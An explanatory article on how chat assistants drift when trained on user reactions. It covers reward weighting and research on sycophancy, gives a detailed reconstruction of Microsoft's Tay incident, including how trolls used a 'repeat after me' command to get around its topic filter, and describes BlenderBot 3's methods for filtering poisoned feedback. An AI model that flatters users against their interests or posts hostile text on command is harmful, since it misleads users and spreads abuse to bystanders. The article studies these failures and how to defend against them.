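# Rapid behavioral drift in chat assistants trained on user reactions, from Tay to the 2025 GPT-4o rollback

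## How chat assistants learn from user reactions

A chat assistant is a program that answers people in ordinary language. Most current ones run on a large language model, which is trained on a vast body of text to predict the next words and then trained further to be useful in conversation. Some assistants also learn from user reactions, which are anything users do in response that developers can train on, such as a reply, a rating, an emoji, an edit they keep or undo, or a return visit the next day. Developers collect these reactions to improve the product. They often succeed, but sometimes the training causes behavioral drift, an unintended change in a deployed assistant's behavior. Two prominent cases are Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft put on Twitter in March 2016, and an update to ChatGPT's GPT-4o model that OpenAI released in April 2025 and withdrew within days.

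### Explicit and implicit reactions

Explicit reactions are deliberate judgments of a reply, such as a thumbs-up, a thumbs-down or a heart. With implicit reactions, the developer infers a judgment from what the user does next. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, a Meta paper by Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), mentions several such signals, including whether the user continues the conversation, the sentiment of the next message, and whether the user comes back the next day. Usage varies, though, and Han and colleagues call even a heart "implicit", although the user has to press on a message and pick it.

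Replies carry the most information. In an example from *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026), a user asks for a yes or no on whether water is wet, gets a full sentence, and replies that they had asked for only a yes or no. The complaint makes clear exactly what went wrong, even though the user clicked nothing. Messages like this are common. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labeled the user messages in 109 conversations from two public collections of chat logs. They counted a message as negative feedback if the user rephrased the request, pointed out an error (with or without a correction) or asked for missing information. In the later turns of a conversation, more than half of user messages contained feedback, though praise was rare.

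Companies want user reactions because they cost almost nothing, arrive in bulk and come from the people the product is for. The usual alternative is to pay annotators to rate replies according to written guidelines, but Han and colleagues argue that annotators' judgments may not match what everyday users care about. Users of Meta's assistant put a heart on only about one message in a thousand, but a large service still collects many hearts at that rate.

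The weakness of training on user reactions is that a reaction records whether one person liked a reply, which can differ from whether the reply was good. Liu and colleagues found that users sometimes praise a model for complying with a request it should have refused, and that the prompts leading to positive feedback were slightly more toxic than average. A developer who simply trains a model toward whatever earned praise will also train it to comply with some requests it should refuse.

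### Two routes from reaction to behavior

In live learning, what users say changes the running system's replies within minutes or hours, and nobody reviews the change first. The crudest version needs no training. The program stores phrases that users type and can reuse them when it answers other people.

A more modern version adjusts the model's weights, the numbers inside it that determine what it writes. In *OpenClaw-RL*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) built such a system for personal assistants. When a user responds, a second model reads the assistant's last message and the response, then votes +1, −1 or 0 several times. The majority vote becomes the score. If the response contains a correction, such as "you should have checked the file first", the second model condenses it into a hint, and training moves the assistant toward what it would have written if it had seen the hint. The system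 then loads the new weights into the running assistant while people keep chatting. In simulations, the assistant adapted to individual users' preferences within about ten sessions. The system has separate components for hosting the users' environments, serving replies, judging them and training, but none for a person to review the new weights.

In batch retraining, which is slower, developers collect reactions, train a new version on them, and test that version before release. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) outlines how the company does this for ChatGPT. Engineers start with a model already trained on large amounts of text. They first apply supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example replies written by people or other models. They then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses to a prompt and each response receives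 one or more scores, called reward signals. An update then makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

No users are present during training to rate the practice responses, so developers commonly train a second model, called a reward model, on past user reactions. It predicts how users would rate a response, such as the chance of a thumbs-up, and that prediction serves as the reward. The reward model applies any pattern it learned from the reactions to every response it scores, including a preference for flattery if users showed one.

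### The combined reward

Developers rarely train on a single signal. OpenAI lists several questions it tries to cover: whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and in line with its published behavior guidelines, and whether users like them. It describes the signals and their "relative weighting" as shaping the final behavior, but it has not published a formula. The standard form, which *BalCapRL* (2026) spells out for models that caption images, is a weighted sum:

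R = w1·r1 + w2·r2 + w3·r3 + ...

Here r1, r2 and so on are the scores a response gets from the different reward signals, the w's are weights the developers choose, and R is the total that training is designed to increase. Raising one weight makes that signal count for more when it disagrees with another, but may change nothing when they agree.

Suppose a user shares a weak business plan, and the model has two candidate responses. The frank one scores 0.9 for correctness and 0.4 for predicted thumbs-up; the flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. With a weight of 1 on correctness and 0.2 on thumbs-up, the frank response scores higher overall, 0.98 to 0.78. If the thumbs-up weight rises above 0.6, the flattering one scores higher, and at a weight of 1 it leads 1.5 to 1.3. Adding a new signal can therefore weaken an existing one even if developers leave the existing signal's weight unchanged, because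 its share of the total shrinks.

A real set of weights looks similar. Han and colleagues gave helpfulness 0.7 and safety 0.3 in all their runs, and set the weight on predicted hearts to 0, 0.1 or 0.3. At the highest setting, helpfulness fell from 70 percent of the total weight to about 54 percent. (They applied each reward to its own set of prompts, so these weights divided up the training effort and did not add up scores on a single response.)

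A weight multiplies a score, so its effect also depends on how widely that score varies. Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, subtracted a penalty from an existing reward, giving R − λS, where S measures how far a response panders to the user. They measured how much both scores varied across 32 responses to the same prompt, and set λ so that the penalty varied three quarters as much as the original reward. Adding scores together also loses information, since a response that is accurate but cold can get the same total as one that is warm but wrong. *GDPO* (2026) analyzes how a common training method, applied to summed rewards, can treat quite different combinations of scores as identical.

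### Continuous drift and step changes

Live learning and batch retraining tend to produce different kinds of drift. In live learning, as with Tay, the assistant changes a little with each exchange or small update, so its behavior can drift while it is in use, and there may be no clean earlier version to compare it with. In batch retraining, users see no change until the new version is released, and then they get the whole change at once, as with the April 2025 update to GPT-4o. This is more abrupt for users, but the developer knows when the change happened and can compare the new version with the old one or go back to it.

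Frequent small updates do not guarantee gradual change, however. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) had small language models work through simulated tasks by day and fine-tuned them each night on the attempts that a judge had accepted. The 127 runs lasted from two weeks to a year. Models that judged their own work improved at first, then decayed over the following weeks. Other models learned from a separate model that judged attempts from the users' reactions. One version of this judge misclassified polite thanks after a failed attempt as approval, and three of its five runs collapsed after the first night of training on those wrongly accepted attempts. Across 97 two-week runs, the share of failures among the accepted attempts strongly predicted how a run ended (rank correlation −0.81).

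An assistant can read user reactions correctly and still learn the wrong lessons. In a customer-service test where the simulated customers could not see whether their request had gone through, 80 percent of the accepted lessons were failures for which the customer had thanked the agent. The models were tiny by current standards and the users were simulated, so the rates are weak evidence about commercial assistants. The same problem still applies to them, because a reaction cannot reflect information the user did not have.

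### Sycophancy and where it comes from

Sycophancy is the most obvious form of drift that can result from training on user ratings. A sycophantic assistant tells users what they want to hear, through flattery, agreement or validation, at the expense of truth or the users' interests. Researchers have debated for some years how much sycophancy comes from training on human approval.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, supplied much of the early evidence. They took 15,000 pairs of responses for which people had already picked a favorite, described each pair by 23 features, and fitted a statistical model to see which features predicted the choice. Matching the user's beliefs was among the strongest predictors, but truthfulness also helped, and no single feature changed the probability of being chosen by more than about six percentage points.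 They then used 266 common misconceptions to test the preference model behind Anthropic's Claude 2, a reward model trained on choices between pairs of responses. It scored a persuasive response endorsing the misconception above a bare correction 95 percent of the time. When the correction also explained the error, the model usually scored the correction higher, but for the hardest misconceptions it still scored the agreeable response higher 45 percent of the time. Human raters also mostly preferred the explained correction, though less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

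The signal contains some bias toward agreement, but Sharma and colleagues got mixed results on whether optimizing for that signal makes a model more sycophantic. Claude 2 was already somewhat sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, and during it the model grew more inclined to praise work the user liked and to repeat the user's mistakes. They also tried best-of-N sampling, which draws N responses and keeps the one a preference model scores highest. Using the same preference model, this made another model less likely to repeat users' mistakes or to bend its answers toward their beliefs.

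Papadatos and Freedman found a clearer exception. They compared Starling-LM, an open model, with OpenChat-3.5, the model it was built from, by asking both for feedback on 100 poems that the user claimed to like or dislike. Reinforcement learning had made Starling-LM only slightly more sycophantic, and best-of-N sampling with Starling's reward model reduced sycophancy as N grew. The same procedure with a different reward model, UltraRM, increased it. They suggest two explanations, which they did not test. Starling's reward model learned only from AI-generated preferences, so it may have avoided some human bias, or it may have been too small to learn that bias.

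*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) offers one way to explain this scatter. In the idealized case, RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) multiplies the probability of each response by exp(β·r), where r is the response's reward and β is the strength of the training, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. If a model initially agrees with a user's false belief 30 percent of the time, and agreeing responses score one point higher than corrections, training raises agreement to 54 percent at β = 1 and 76 percent at β = 2. If corrections score higher, the same training reduces agreement, so the effect depends on which response the reward favors for a given prompt. Shapira and colleagues measured several public reward models on questions where the user suggested a wrong answer, and found that the average reward favored agreement on roughly 30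 to 40 percent of prompts. Best-of-N sampling raised sycophancy on those prompts and lowered it on the rest.

Two later studies question how much preference training, the stage in which a model learns from choices between responses, contributes to sycophancy. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three open models on three sycophancy benchmarks at each stage of their training. Preference training raised the score in four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points in those four. By the end of supervised fine-tuning, each model already had at least 92 percent of its score after preference training. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, think earlier studies disagreed partly because they measured two different behaviors. Every model already tended to defer to claims in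 the prompt before any fine-tuning. The tendency to drop a correct answer when the user objects came mostly from later training and had appeared by the end of supervised fine-tuning.

This makes it hard to argue that preference training is the main origin of sycophancy, at least in models of about 3 to 8 billion parameters, the size range behind both studies' main results. However, Yang and colleagues point out that much of the fine-tuning data came from larger models that had themselves been through preference training, so it may still have had some indirect influence. Shapira and colleagues' result concerns a separate question, which is how one update can add to a model's sycophancy, wherever most of it came from. If a model already agrees too often on some prompts, a reward that favors agreement can amplify that tendency.

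Ratings from actual users may also favor agreement more than the ratings in some of these experiments. The human raters in Sharma and colleagues' misconception test were not the people who held the misconception. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that rewards favor sycophancy more when people judge responses to their own prompts, because a rater who shares the mistake in a prompt will tend to reward a response that repeats it. They have not tested this, but a thumbs-up in a chat app normally comes from the person who asked the question.

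## Tay on Twitter, March 2016

Tay was a chatbot that Microsoft opened to the American public on March 23, 2016, and took offline about 16 hours later, after it posted racist, sexist and antisemitic messages. Many of the worst messages came from a command that made Tay repeat whatever a user typed, which it could do without learning anything from the text. Tay became the standard example of a program that users corrupted by talking to it, but that description may be only partly right.

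### What Microsoft built

Microsoft's research arm and its Bing search unit built Tay, as Vanian (2016) reported in *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot*. They aimed it at 18- to 24-year-olds in the United States and gave it the persona of a 19-year-old American girl. People could talk to it publicly or privately on Twitter, or on the messaging apps Kik and GroupMe. Microsoft described the project as research on "conversational understanding", but also meant it to be fun. For instance, Tay could comment on photos, or circle a face in a picture and put a caption over it.

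Microsoft had reason to expect a friendly reception for Tay because XiaoIce, a similar chatbot it had released in China in 2014, was popular. Santa Clara University's *A Tale of Two Chatbots* cites a New York Times report that millions of young Chinese exchanged messages with XiaoIce every day, often after a breakup or the loss of a job. On the day Tay launched, Fortune (2016) reported that XiaoIce had an audience of 15 million on the social network Weibo. Peter Lee, Microsoft's head of research, later said the company had hoped to repeat this success with Tay, according to a Washington Post article preserved in the AI Incident Database.

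According to the blogger Hobson, Microsoft said that Tay's replies drew on public data that the developers had anonymized, cleaned and filtered, and on text by a staff that included improvisational comedians. Microsoft also advertised on Tay's website that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets", and that the experience could therefore become more personal.

Fortune reported that Tay would record its conversations to tailor its speech to specific people. If that was all it did, a hostile user could spoil only their own conversation. If Tay also added what people said to a common stock of phrases, or trained a shared model on it, one user's abuse could turn up in a stranger's chat. Microsoft did not explain which of these Tay did, and it declined to tell NPR how it had written Tay's algorithm (Public Radio Tulsa, 2016).

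Outsiders could only guess how Tay produced its replies. According to Smerity, a machine learning blog, Tay probably resembled Google's Neural Conversational Model, a neural network that reads the preceding messages and writes a reply one word at a time. An anonymous commenter who claimed to have worked on an early version of Tay called it a search engine, which would suggest that it looked up existing replies rather than composing new ones. The difference affects how fast Tay could have learned, because only a neural network would have needed further training before reusing a new phrase.

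Tay also followed some handwritten rules. New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm* mentions prepared answers on sensitive subjects, such as the death of Eric Garner after a police officer put him in a chokehold in 2014. So at least some of Tay's replies bypassed its main system, whatever that system was.

### The day by the clock

The most detailed reconstruction of the day is by Russell Thomas, then a doctoral student in computational social science at George Mason University, who published it on the blog Exploring Possibility Space (2016). His times appear to be Pacific. He marked later updates to his post as Pacific time, and he puts the first thread about Tay on the message board 4chan at 11:00 am, while *Tay AI*, an entry in the internet culture encyclopedia Know Your Meme, puts it at around 2 pm Eastern. The 16:50 he gives for the discovery of the "repeat after me" command would therefore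 be about 7:50 pm Eastern.

Some other times can be worked out to the minute, because each tweet's ID number encodes when it was posted, and Know Your Meme's entry links to several of the relevant tweets. The first tweet's ID gives 8:14 am Eastern, which matches the 1:14 pm Nigerian time reported in TechCabal's *Microsoft created an AI bot and the internet gave it a crash course in racism* (2016).

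| Eastern time, March 23–24 | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 8:14 am | Tay posts its first tweet | Know Your Meme, TechCabal |
| About 2 pm | A thread about Tay opens on /pol/, 4chan's politics board | Know Your Meme, Thomas |
| About 7:50 pm | A Twitter user finds that Tay obeys "repeat after me" | Thomas |
| About 7:55 pm | Another user posts instructions on /pol/ | Thomas |
| 9:31 pm | Game developer Zoë Quinn complains publicly about Tay | Tweet number, from Know Your Meme |
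| 12:20 am | Tay signs off | Tweet number, from Know Your Meme |
| 1:56 am | A widely shared tweet mocks Tay's turn to "full nazi" | Tweet number, from Know Your Meme |

For nearly six hours Tay mostly made small talk. Then users of /pol/, who enjoy provoking outsiders, took an interest. One thread there drew 315 replies, and people posted screenshots of their attempts to get Tay to discuss Hitler and the board's other favorite themes. Thomas read the threads and concluded that the users were trolling at random, with no idea how Tay worked. By his account, they got plenty of laughs in the first few hours but did not corrupt Tay.

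The command changed that. When a user told Tay to repeat after them, Tay agreed, the user typed a sentence, and Tay posted it under its own name. Five minutes after the discovery, anyone reading /pol/ had instructions and a demonstration. Tay stayed online for another four and a half hours. Misreading Thomas's 16:50 as Eastern time would make that seven and a half hours, and the decline would look slower than it was.

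Tay signed off 16 hours and 6 minutes after its first tweet. The "16 hours" given in some accounts is rounded, and the "less than 24 hours" given in others is only an upper limit. The 15 hours mentioned in The Verge's *Twitter taught Microsoft's AI chatbot to be a racist asshole in less than a day* (2016) is the span of a few contradictory tweets about feminism.

In that time Tay posted more than 96,000 tweets by most counts, or about 100 a minute, though an IEEE Spectrum article, also in the AI Incident Database, gives 95,000. A week later the account had more than 200,000 followers (Meyer, 2016, *Microsoft's Tay 'AI' Bot Returns, Disastrously*), but it had been in the news for days by then, so that number is a poor guide to how many people followed it on March 23.

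### Did Tay learn, or only repeat?

Much of the early coverage assumed that trolls had taught Tay to post hateful messages. BuzzFeed News' *How The Internet Turned Microsoft's AI Chatbot Into A Neo-Nazi* reported that Tay learned from racist remarks until it began to produce them on its own. Academic work has often started from the same assumption. Neff and Nagy's *Talking to Bots* (2016), a study of how users saw Tay's personality, describes the chatbot as learning from its interactions on Twitter.

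MITRE ATLAS, the American nonprofit MITRE's public catalog of attacks on AI systems, contains the most formal version of this view. It classifies the incident as data poisoning, which means feeding a learning system inputs meant to corrupt its behavior. In MITRE's account, Tay used its conversations as training data, and hostile users skewed that data by making Tay repeat offensive text. Tay then began using such language unprompted with innocent users.

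This account works only if the text that Tay repeated on command also became material for its later replies. Thomas originally wrote in his post that Tay could reuse and remix the repeated phrases, and that it used them more as the trolls kept talking to it. He then looked for examples and found none. In an update the same day, he wrote that that paragraph of the post was wrong and that Tay seemed to have repeated the text only when told to.

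The security specialist Davi Ottenheimer had noticed the command before Thomas did, and judged it more harshly. In flyingpenguin's *Repeat After Me* (2016), he called it a back door that Microsoft had left open, and compared it to a card reader that still accepts the test cards used to set it up. He reported analyzing tens of thousands of tweets and finding that dictation caused almost all of the offensive ones. In his view, many people missed this because trolls shared screenshots of only the last step, so Tay appeared to be speaking for itself.

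Thomas also suggested that the command may have come from ALICE, an older open-source chatbot with a "repeat after me" rule written in AIML, a language for chatbot scripts. Such a rule pairs a pattern in the user's message with a response, which can be the user's own words, and involves no learning. Thomas inferred that Microsoft had reused ALICE's rules, or similar ones, and had failed to remove this one. He had not seen Tay's code, so this remains an educated guess.

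Ottenheimer cited The Verge as agreeing with him, but he quoted only half of what it found. The Verge searched Tay's tweets and reported that many of the nastiest were copies of what users had typed. It also reported that some of the weirder ones had come unprompted, and the argument that Tay was learning depends on those tweets.

In the most cited example, a user asked during an ordinary chat whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, and Tay answered that Gervais had "learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism". Nobody had told Tay to repeat that. Thomas accepted this as a real exception, but thought it looked like a typical mistake by a program that generates sentences from a large body of text and wrongly joins related topics. Hitler, totalitarianism and atheism appear together in many online arguments, so Tay could have produced the sentence without help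 from /pol/.

The Verge also tweeted the name "Bruce Jenner" at Tay, or found others who had. Tay's replies ranged from praise of Caitlyn Jenner as a hero to a complaint that she "isn't a real woman yet she won woman of the year". Again, no one had asked for either phrase. Jenner won the award in 2015, and people had been making the same complaint online for months before Tay launched. The mixture of praise and insult also looks more like a sample of public opinion than the result of trolling.

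Tay's tweets about feminism are weaker evidence. Tay once called feminism a cancer and another time said it loved feminism. The Express Tribune reported that Tay tweeted "feminism is cancer" in reply to a user who had just said the same thing. Tay evidently sometimes echoed users without the command, and a reader who sees only the reply could easily mistake the echo for an opinion Tay had picked up earlier.

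Two other exchanges are harder to explain as echoes. Know Your Meme's entry has a screenshot in which a user asks whether the Holocaust happened and Tay answers that "it was made up". The question contains nothing for Tay to copy. However, those four words could answer thousands of questions about whether something happened, so a program that looks up plausible replies might have chosen them regardless of the subject. In the other exchange, a reporter for MIT Technology Review joked that Tay could not handle another user's request, since it had already failed to say whether it preferred Katy Perry's music to Taylor Swift's. Tay replied to both by accusing Swift of rape. The reporter was not trying to provoke it and had not used the command.

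So Tay did sometimes produce offensive replies of its own, including to people who had done nothing to invite them, and the command therefore doesn't explain all of Tay's offensive replies. But these examples don't establish MITRE's account, because none of them shows Tay picking up a phrase from one user and later using it in a conversation with another.

A third possibility is that Tay was offensive before any user reached it. Smerity argued that it was, because Microsoft had not filtered its training data well enough. This would explain the Gervais and Jenner tweets at least as well as learning would. It does less to explain why the trouble became so much worse in the evening, but the command explains that.

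Microsoft's statements changed as the story developed, and they do not settle the question. On March 24, the company first called Tay a machine learning project and said that "as it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate". It later blamed a coordinated effort by some users to abuse Tay's "commenting skills". In his March 25 apology, *Learning from Tay's introduction*, Lee wrote that a coordinated attack had exploited a vulnerability. This moved the explanation from learning toward an exploit, but Lee did not identify the vulnerability or say whether anything the attackers typed had stayed in the system.

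Microsoft's logs could settle whether users' messages corrupted Tay. They might show which component produced each reply, whether text repeated on command went into a shared store, and whether unprompted abuse became more common after 7:50 pm. They would also cover the private conversations on Twitter, Kik and GroupMe, which outsiders never saw. Thomas quotes another developer whose chatbot turned racist a day or two after activation. That developer used the logs to trace the problem to one particularly vitriolic user.

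No one outside Microsoft has such records for Tay, and even the public tweets are mostly gone. Heinz (2016), in *TayTweets Dataset?*, asked other internet researchers for a copy that April. One of them searched and found about 122,000 tweets mentioning Tay but none by Tay itself. The tweets survived only in scattered archived pages and screenshots, which people had mostly saved because the tweets were shocking. Ottenheimer's count therefore cannot be checked, and he described his published examples as a small, non-random sample.

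Copying probably accounts for most of the worst tweets, and Tay's original data could account for most of the rest. It is plausible but unproven that Tay learned lasting behavior from the trolls.

If that is right, Tay is a weaker example of live learning than people usually assume, since removing one command would have prevented most of the damage.

### Who noticed, and how

The people Tay insulted were among the first to object. Zoë Quinn had been a main target of Gamergate, an online harassment campaign that began in 2014, and Tay repeated some of that campaign's abuse. Quinn posted a complaint at 9:31 pm, about an hour and forty minutes after the command was discovered and almost three hours before Tay signed off. Other users spread the news through screenshots. An hour and a half after the sign-off, Gerald Mellor posted the best-known summary, a tweet about Tay going from "humans are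 super cool" to "full nazi" in less than a day. It helped make the incident famous but came too late to play a part in ending it.

It is unclear exactly when Microsoft noticed the abuse. The company said it became aware within the first 24 hours. According to Know Your Meme, which cites the website SocialHax, Microsoft deleted racist tweets and altered Tay's learning on the day Tay launched, but The Verge reported that the cleanup began the following morning. Quartz's *Microsoft's AI millennial chatbot became a racist jerk after less than a day on Twitter* (2016) adds that Microsoft blocked users who had prompted the offensive tweets. If SocialHax was right, staff knew about the problem for some time and tried to manage it while Tay was still tweeting.

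IEEE Spectrum attributed the suspension to users' outrage, but *Why We Should Have Seen That Coming* (Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky, 2017), a paper on the ethics of software that learns, notes that Lee's apology leaves open whether Microsoft was reacting to Tay's tweets or to the public's objections to them. The paper also raises the possibility that Microsoft left Tay running as long as it could to learn more from the conversations. There is no direct evidence for that, but nothing Microsoft published rules it out. Tay's last message said only that it needed sleep after so many conversations.

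### Why the checks missed it

Lee's apology said that Microsoft had built "a lot of filtering" into Tay, run extensive studies with diverse groups of users, and stress-tested it under a variety of conditions. He gave no details of these precautions, so we can only say how each could have failed.

Sources at Microsoft told BuzzFeed News that Tay had some filters for vulgarity, and Thomas found a prepared response that shut down talk of Gamergate. But the filters do not seem to have covered every way text could reach Twitter. In one exchange that BuzzFeed News reproduced, a user tried to get an antisemitic remark out of Tay, and Tay replied that it did not comment on such issues. Tay apparently had a rule for that subject, but the user then got around it with the command "repeat after me".

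A filter that looks for forbidden words also misses replies that are offensive only in context. "It was made up" contains no offensive word, but it was Holocaust denial because of the question Tay was answering. When users sent Tay a picture of Hitler, it added the kind of playful caption that it might have put on anyone's face. A filter that read only the caption would not have flagged it.

User studies can show whether ordinary people enjoy a product, but they are poor at finding rare abuse. Suppose one person in 10,000 would think of making Tay repeat a slur. A study with 500 participants would have about a 5 percent chance of including such a person, while a group of 50,000 members of the public would have a chance of over 99 percent. These numbers are invented, since Microsoft did not say how many people took part in its studies. Participants also have little reason to misbehave without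 an audience and no way to pass a trick on to thousands of others, whereas on March 23 one user's discovery became public knowledge in five minutes.

Stress tests can include deliberate abuse, and Lee's description of the failure as a "critical oversight for this specific attack" implies that Microsoft had tried some kinds. But testers can only try what occurs to them. If the command was left over from an older set of rules, as Thomas suspected, the testers may not have known it existed. He therefore blamed poor quality control more than a failure to anticipate trolls. Someone should have reviewed the list of Tay's functions and removed the command.

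Miller and colleagues also identify a limit on testing any program that learns after release. Ordinary software stays fixed once it ships, so earlier tests still apply to the version people use. A learning program can change with every conversation, and its developers can only test the version they have. This may have contributed to what happened with Tay, depending on how much it learned, but it would have been a problem eventually.

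XiaoIce probably gave Microsoft false reassurance too. BuzzFeed News noted that the company had released similar bots in China and Japan and had seen nothing like this. Millions of friendly conversations on Weibo were decent evidence that people would like such a chatbot, but much weaker evidence of how it would fare on Twitter, where anyone could watch the results and an organized group had been harassing people for years. Keeping hostile users out of the learning data, as Meta later tried to do with its chatbot BlenderBot 3, would not have been enough either, because the command worked whether or not Tay learned from it.

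### The return on March 30, and Zo

Lee promised that Tay would come back only when Microsoft was confident it could "better anticipate malicious intent". Tay came back by accident five days later. Early on March 30, the account began sending users the message "You are too fast, please take a rest" several times a second. Meyer describes it as stuck in a loop, partly talking to itself. It also posted about smoking drugs in front of the police. According to Know Your Meme, the account posted 4,200 tweets in 15 minutes before it went quiet again.

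Thomas speculated that someone had hacked the account. Microsoft said it had put Tay online by mistake during testing. This second failure had nothing to do with learning from users, but it suggested that the company did not have close control of its experiment.

Tay did not return after that. In December 2016, Microsoft released a successor named Zo (Wikipedia, *Tay (chatbot)*). The company designed Zo to avoid politics and religion, which gave trolls less to exploit but also made it deflect innocent questions on those subjects.

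### Should Microsoft have seen it coming?

Many critics thought Microsoft should have done more to prevent Tay's behavior. The technology analyst Azeem Azhar argued that Tay should have refused to engage with words such as "Holocaust" and "genocide", and that Microsoft should have prevented it from repeating users' comments at all. Fortune (2016) pointed to a precedent from the year before, when the website Gawker tricked a Coca-Cola Twitter bot. Bryson (2016), in *Bot authoring is not tool building*, argued that Microsoft should have known better because the state of the art was already higher, though she gave the company credit for taking responsibility for its mistake.

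Miller and colleagues make the broadest case, building on their 2008 warning that developers cannot excuse a learning program's behavior by saying they did not know what it would do. They argue that Microsoft may not have foreseen this particular attack on Tay, but should have expected surprises and prepared for them. At a minimum, they say, people should have monitored Tay closely during its first 24 hours, which they believe would have kept the public from seeing any of the offensive tweets.

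That would have required someone to approve each tweet before it went out, which may have been practical even at 100 tweets a minute. A reviewer who spent five seconds on each tweet could handle 12 a minute, so eight or nine people working at a time could have kept up with the average rate. Busy periods and private messages would have required more reviewers, and replies would have arrived more slowly, but this was within Microsoft's means for a single day. A cheaper option would have been to let the tweets through and have a few people ready to switch Tay off. The public would still have seen some abuse, but perhaps for less than four and a half hours.

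The paper's larger argument, that Tay shows a problem inherent in learning software, is less secure because it depends on Tay having learned its bad behavior. If most of that behavior came from a forgotten command, Tay had an ordinary software defect, and the usual remedy of more thorough testing before release would have helped a great deal.

In his reply to critics, Lee took full responsibility on Microsoft's behalf for not foreseeing the misuse. But he said the company could not fully predict how people would misuse such a system without learning from mistakes, and that developing AI well meant testing it with many people, often in public. This is a reasonable defense for missing unusual attacks, but a poor one for missing "repeat after me", which was already a familiar feature of older chatbots and would have taken a tester less than a minute to try.

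## BlenderBot 3, a public chatbot that filtered hostile feedback

In August 2022, Meta put a chatbot called BlenderBot 3 on a public website for adults in the United States, planning to train later versions on their conversations and ratings. Microsoft had promised something similar for Tay, which Meta's researchers cited in *BlenderBot 3* as an example of the trouble hostile users can cause (Shuster, Xu et al., 2022). Meta (2022) said publicly that not everyone who uses chatbots has good intentions, and that it had developed algorithms to distinguish helpful responses from harmful examples.

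### Ratings, reasons and batches

Users could give any of the chatbot's messages a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. A thumbs-down opened a menu of reasons: off topic, nonsensical or incorrect, rude or inappropriate, spam, or something else. The chatbot then apologized with a stock sentence and sometimes asked what it could have done better, and users could reply in their own words. The menu made a thumbs-down more useful, since a rude answer and an irrelevant one need different fixes.

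None of these ratings changed the chatbot while people were using it. Shuster and colleagues called their goal "continual" learning, but explained in a footnote that they would train in large batches rather than update the model online. Their discussion of the risks suggests that they did this for safety. They expected some users to try to teach the chatbot misinformation or abuse, and they knew their filters would miss some of it. They therefore said that nobody should deploy a retrained model before studying how the new data had affected its safety, and live learning would leave no time for that.

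BlenderBot 3 also had a list of forbidden keywords and a safety classifier, a separate model that checked each user message and each reply. If either message looked unsafe, the chatbot changed the subject. It would also have checked replies that only repeated the user's words, which Tay seems not to have done for its "repeat after me" command.

The chatbot still embarrassed Meta within days. *Meta asked users to test its A.I. chatbot* (Hearing, 2022) reported that it repeated stereotypes about Jewish people and gave seemingly uncertain answers about whether Joe Biden had won the 2020 election. Meta had not yet retrained it on public conversations, so these remarks must have come from its original training data, its internet searches or the conversations in which it made them. This makes it more plausible that Tay could also have produced some of its offensive replies without learning them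 from trolls.

Meta left BlenderBot 3 online. The company said it had already collected 70,000 conversations for improving the chatbot, according to Fortune (2022). The article contrasted Meta's decision with Tay's swift removal and considered Meta's approach reasonable for a research demo. Users had to agree not to deliberately provoke the chatbot into offensive statements, research director Joelle Pineau said in a post by Meta AI (2022), but many did so anyway.

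### How the filter scored messages and users

In *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) studied how a system could learn from honest users, whom they called helpers, while ignoring trolls. In their main test, simulated users labeled messages as safe or unsafe, and a classifier had to learn the difference from those labels. Paid workers had already labeled the messages, so the researchers knew the right answers. Each user had about ten messages. Half the users were helpers, who labeled everything correctly. The other half were trolls, who gave the wrong label 80 percent of the time, so about 40 percent of all labels were wrong.

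The filter first had to find suspicious labels without knowing the right answers. It split the data into several parts, trained a model on all but one, and used that model to predict the labels in the remaining part. It repeated this until every message had a prediction. If a user's label disagreed with the prediction, the label was suspect. This can work because correct labels still outnumber wrong ones, so the model tends to learn the correct pattern.

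Ju and colleagues then compared several ways to use these disagreements. Some methods handled each message separately, either dropping a suspect message or reversing its label. Others dropped everything from a user if too many of that user's labels disagreed with the predictions. A combined method dropped the worst users entirely, then dropped suspect messages from everyone else.

Another method gave each message a score that also took the user's record into account:

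score = α·f + (1 − α)·g

Here f is the probability that the model assigned to the label the user chose, g is the average of f over that user's other messages, and α sets how much the message itself counts. The filter drops messages that score below a threshold. Suppose two users both label a borderline message as safe, and the model assigns that label a probability of 0.5. The first user's other labels average 0.9 and the second user's average 0.2. If α is 0.5, the first user's message scores 0.7 and the second's scores 0.35. With a threshold of 0.5, the filter keeps the first and drops the second, although the messages and labels are identical.

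The table gives the final classifier's error rate for each method when half the users were trolls.

| Method | What happens to the data | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | Everything stays | 31% |
| Softened labels | Everything stays, but the model's own predictions partly replace users' labels | 24% |
| Message reversal | Suspect labels change to the opposite | 23% |
| User removal | All messages from suspect users go | 23% |
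| Message removal | Suspect messages go | 19% |
| Blended score | Messages with a low combined score go | 15% |
| User and message removal | The worst users go, then suspect messages from the rest | 12% |
| Perfect knowledge | All troll data goes | 8% |

Removing all of a user's messages worked less well than removing single messages, because trolls labeled some messages correctly and the filter discarded those too. The combined method achieved most of the possible improvement, though only 54 percent of what it discarded was troll data. When there were no trolls, it raised the error rate only slightly, from 4 to 5 percent.

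The filters failed against one kind of troll, the "gaslight trolls", who submitted only unsafe messages that were worded to be hard for a classifier to recognize, and who labeled them all safe. The error rate was 21 percent without a filter. No method lowered it, and the combined method raised it to 28 percent. Ju and colleagues suggest this was partly because the data contained no correctly labeled examples of such messages. If everyone who submits a certain kind of message gives it the same wrong label, a model trained on those labels will tend to predict that label too, so the filter will not flag the messages as suspicious.

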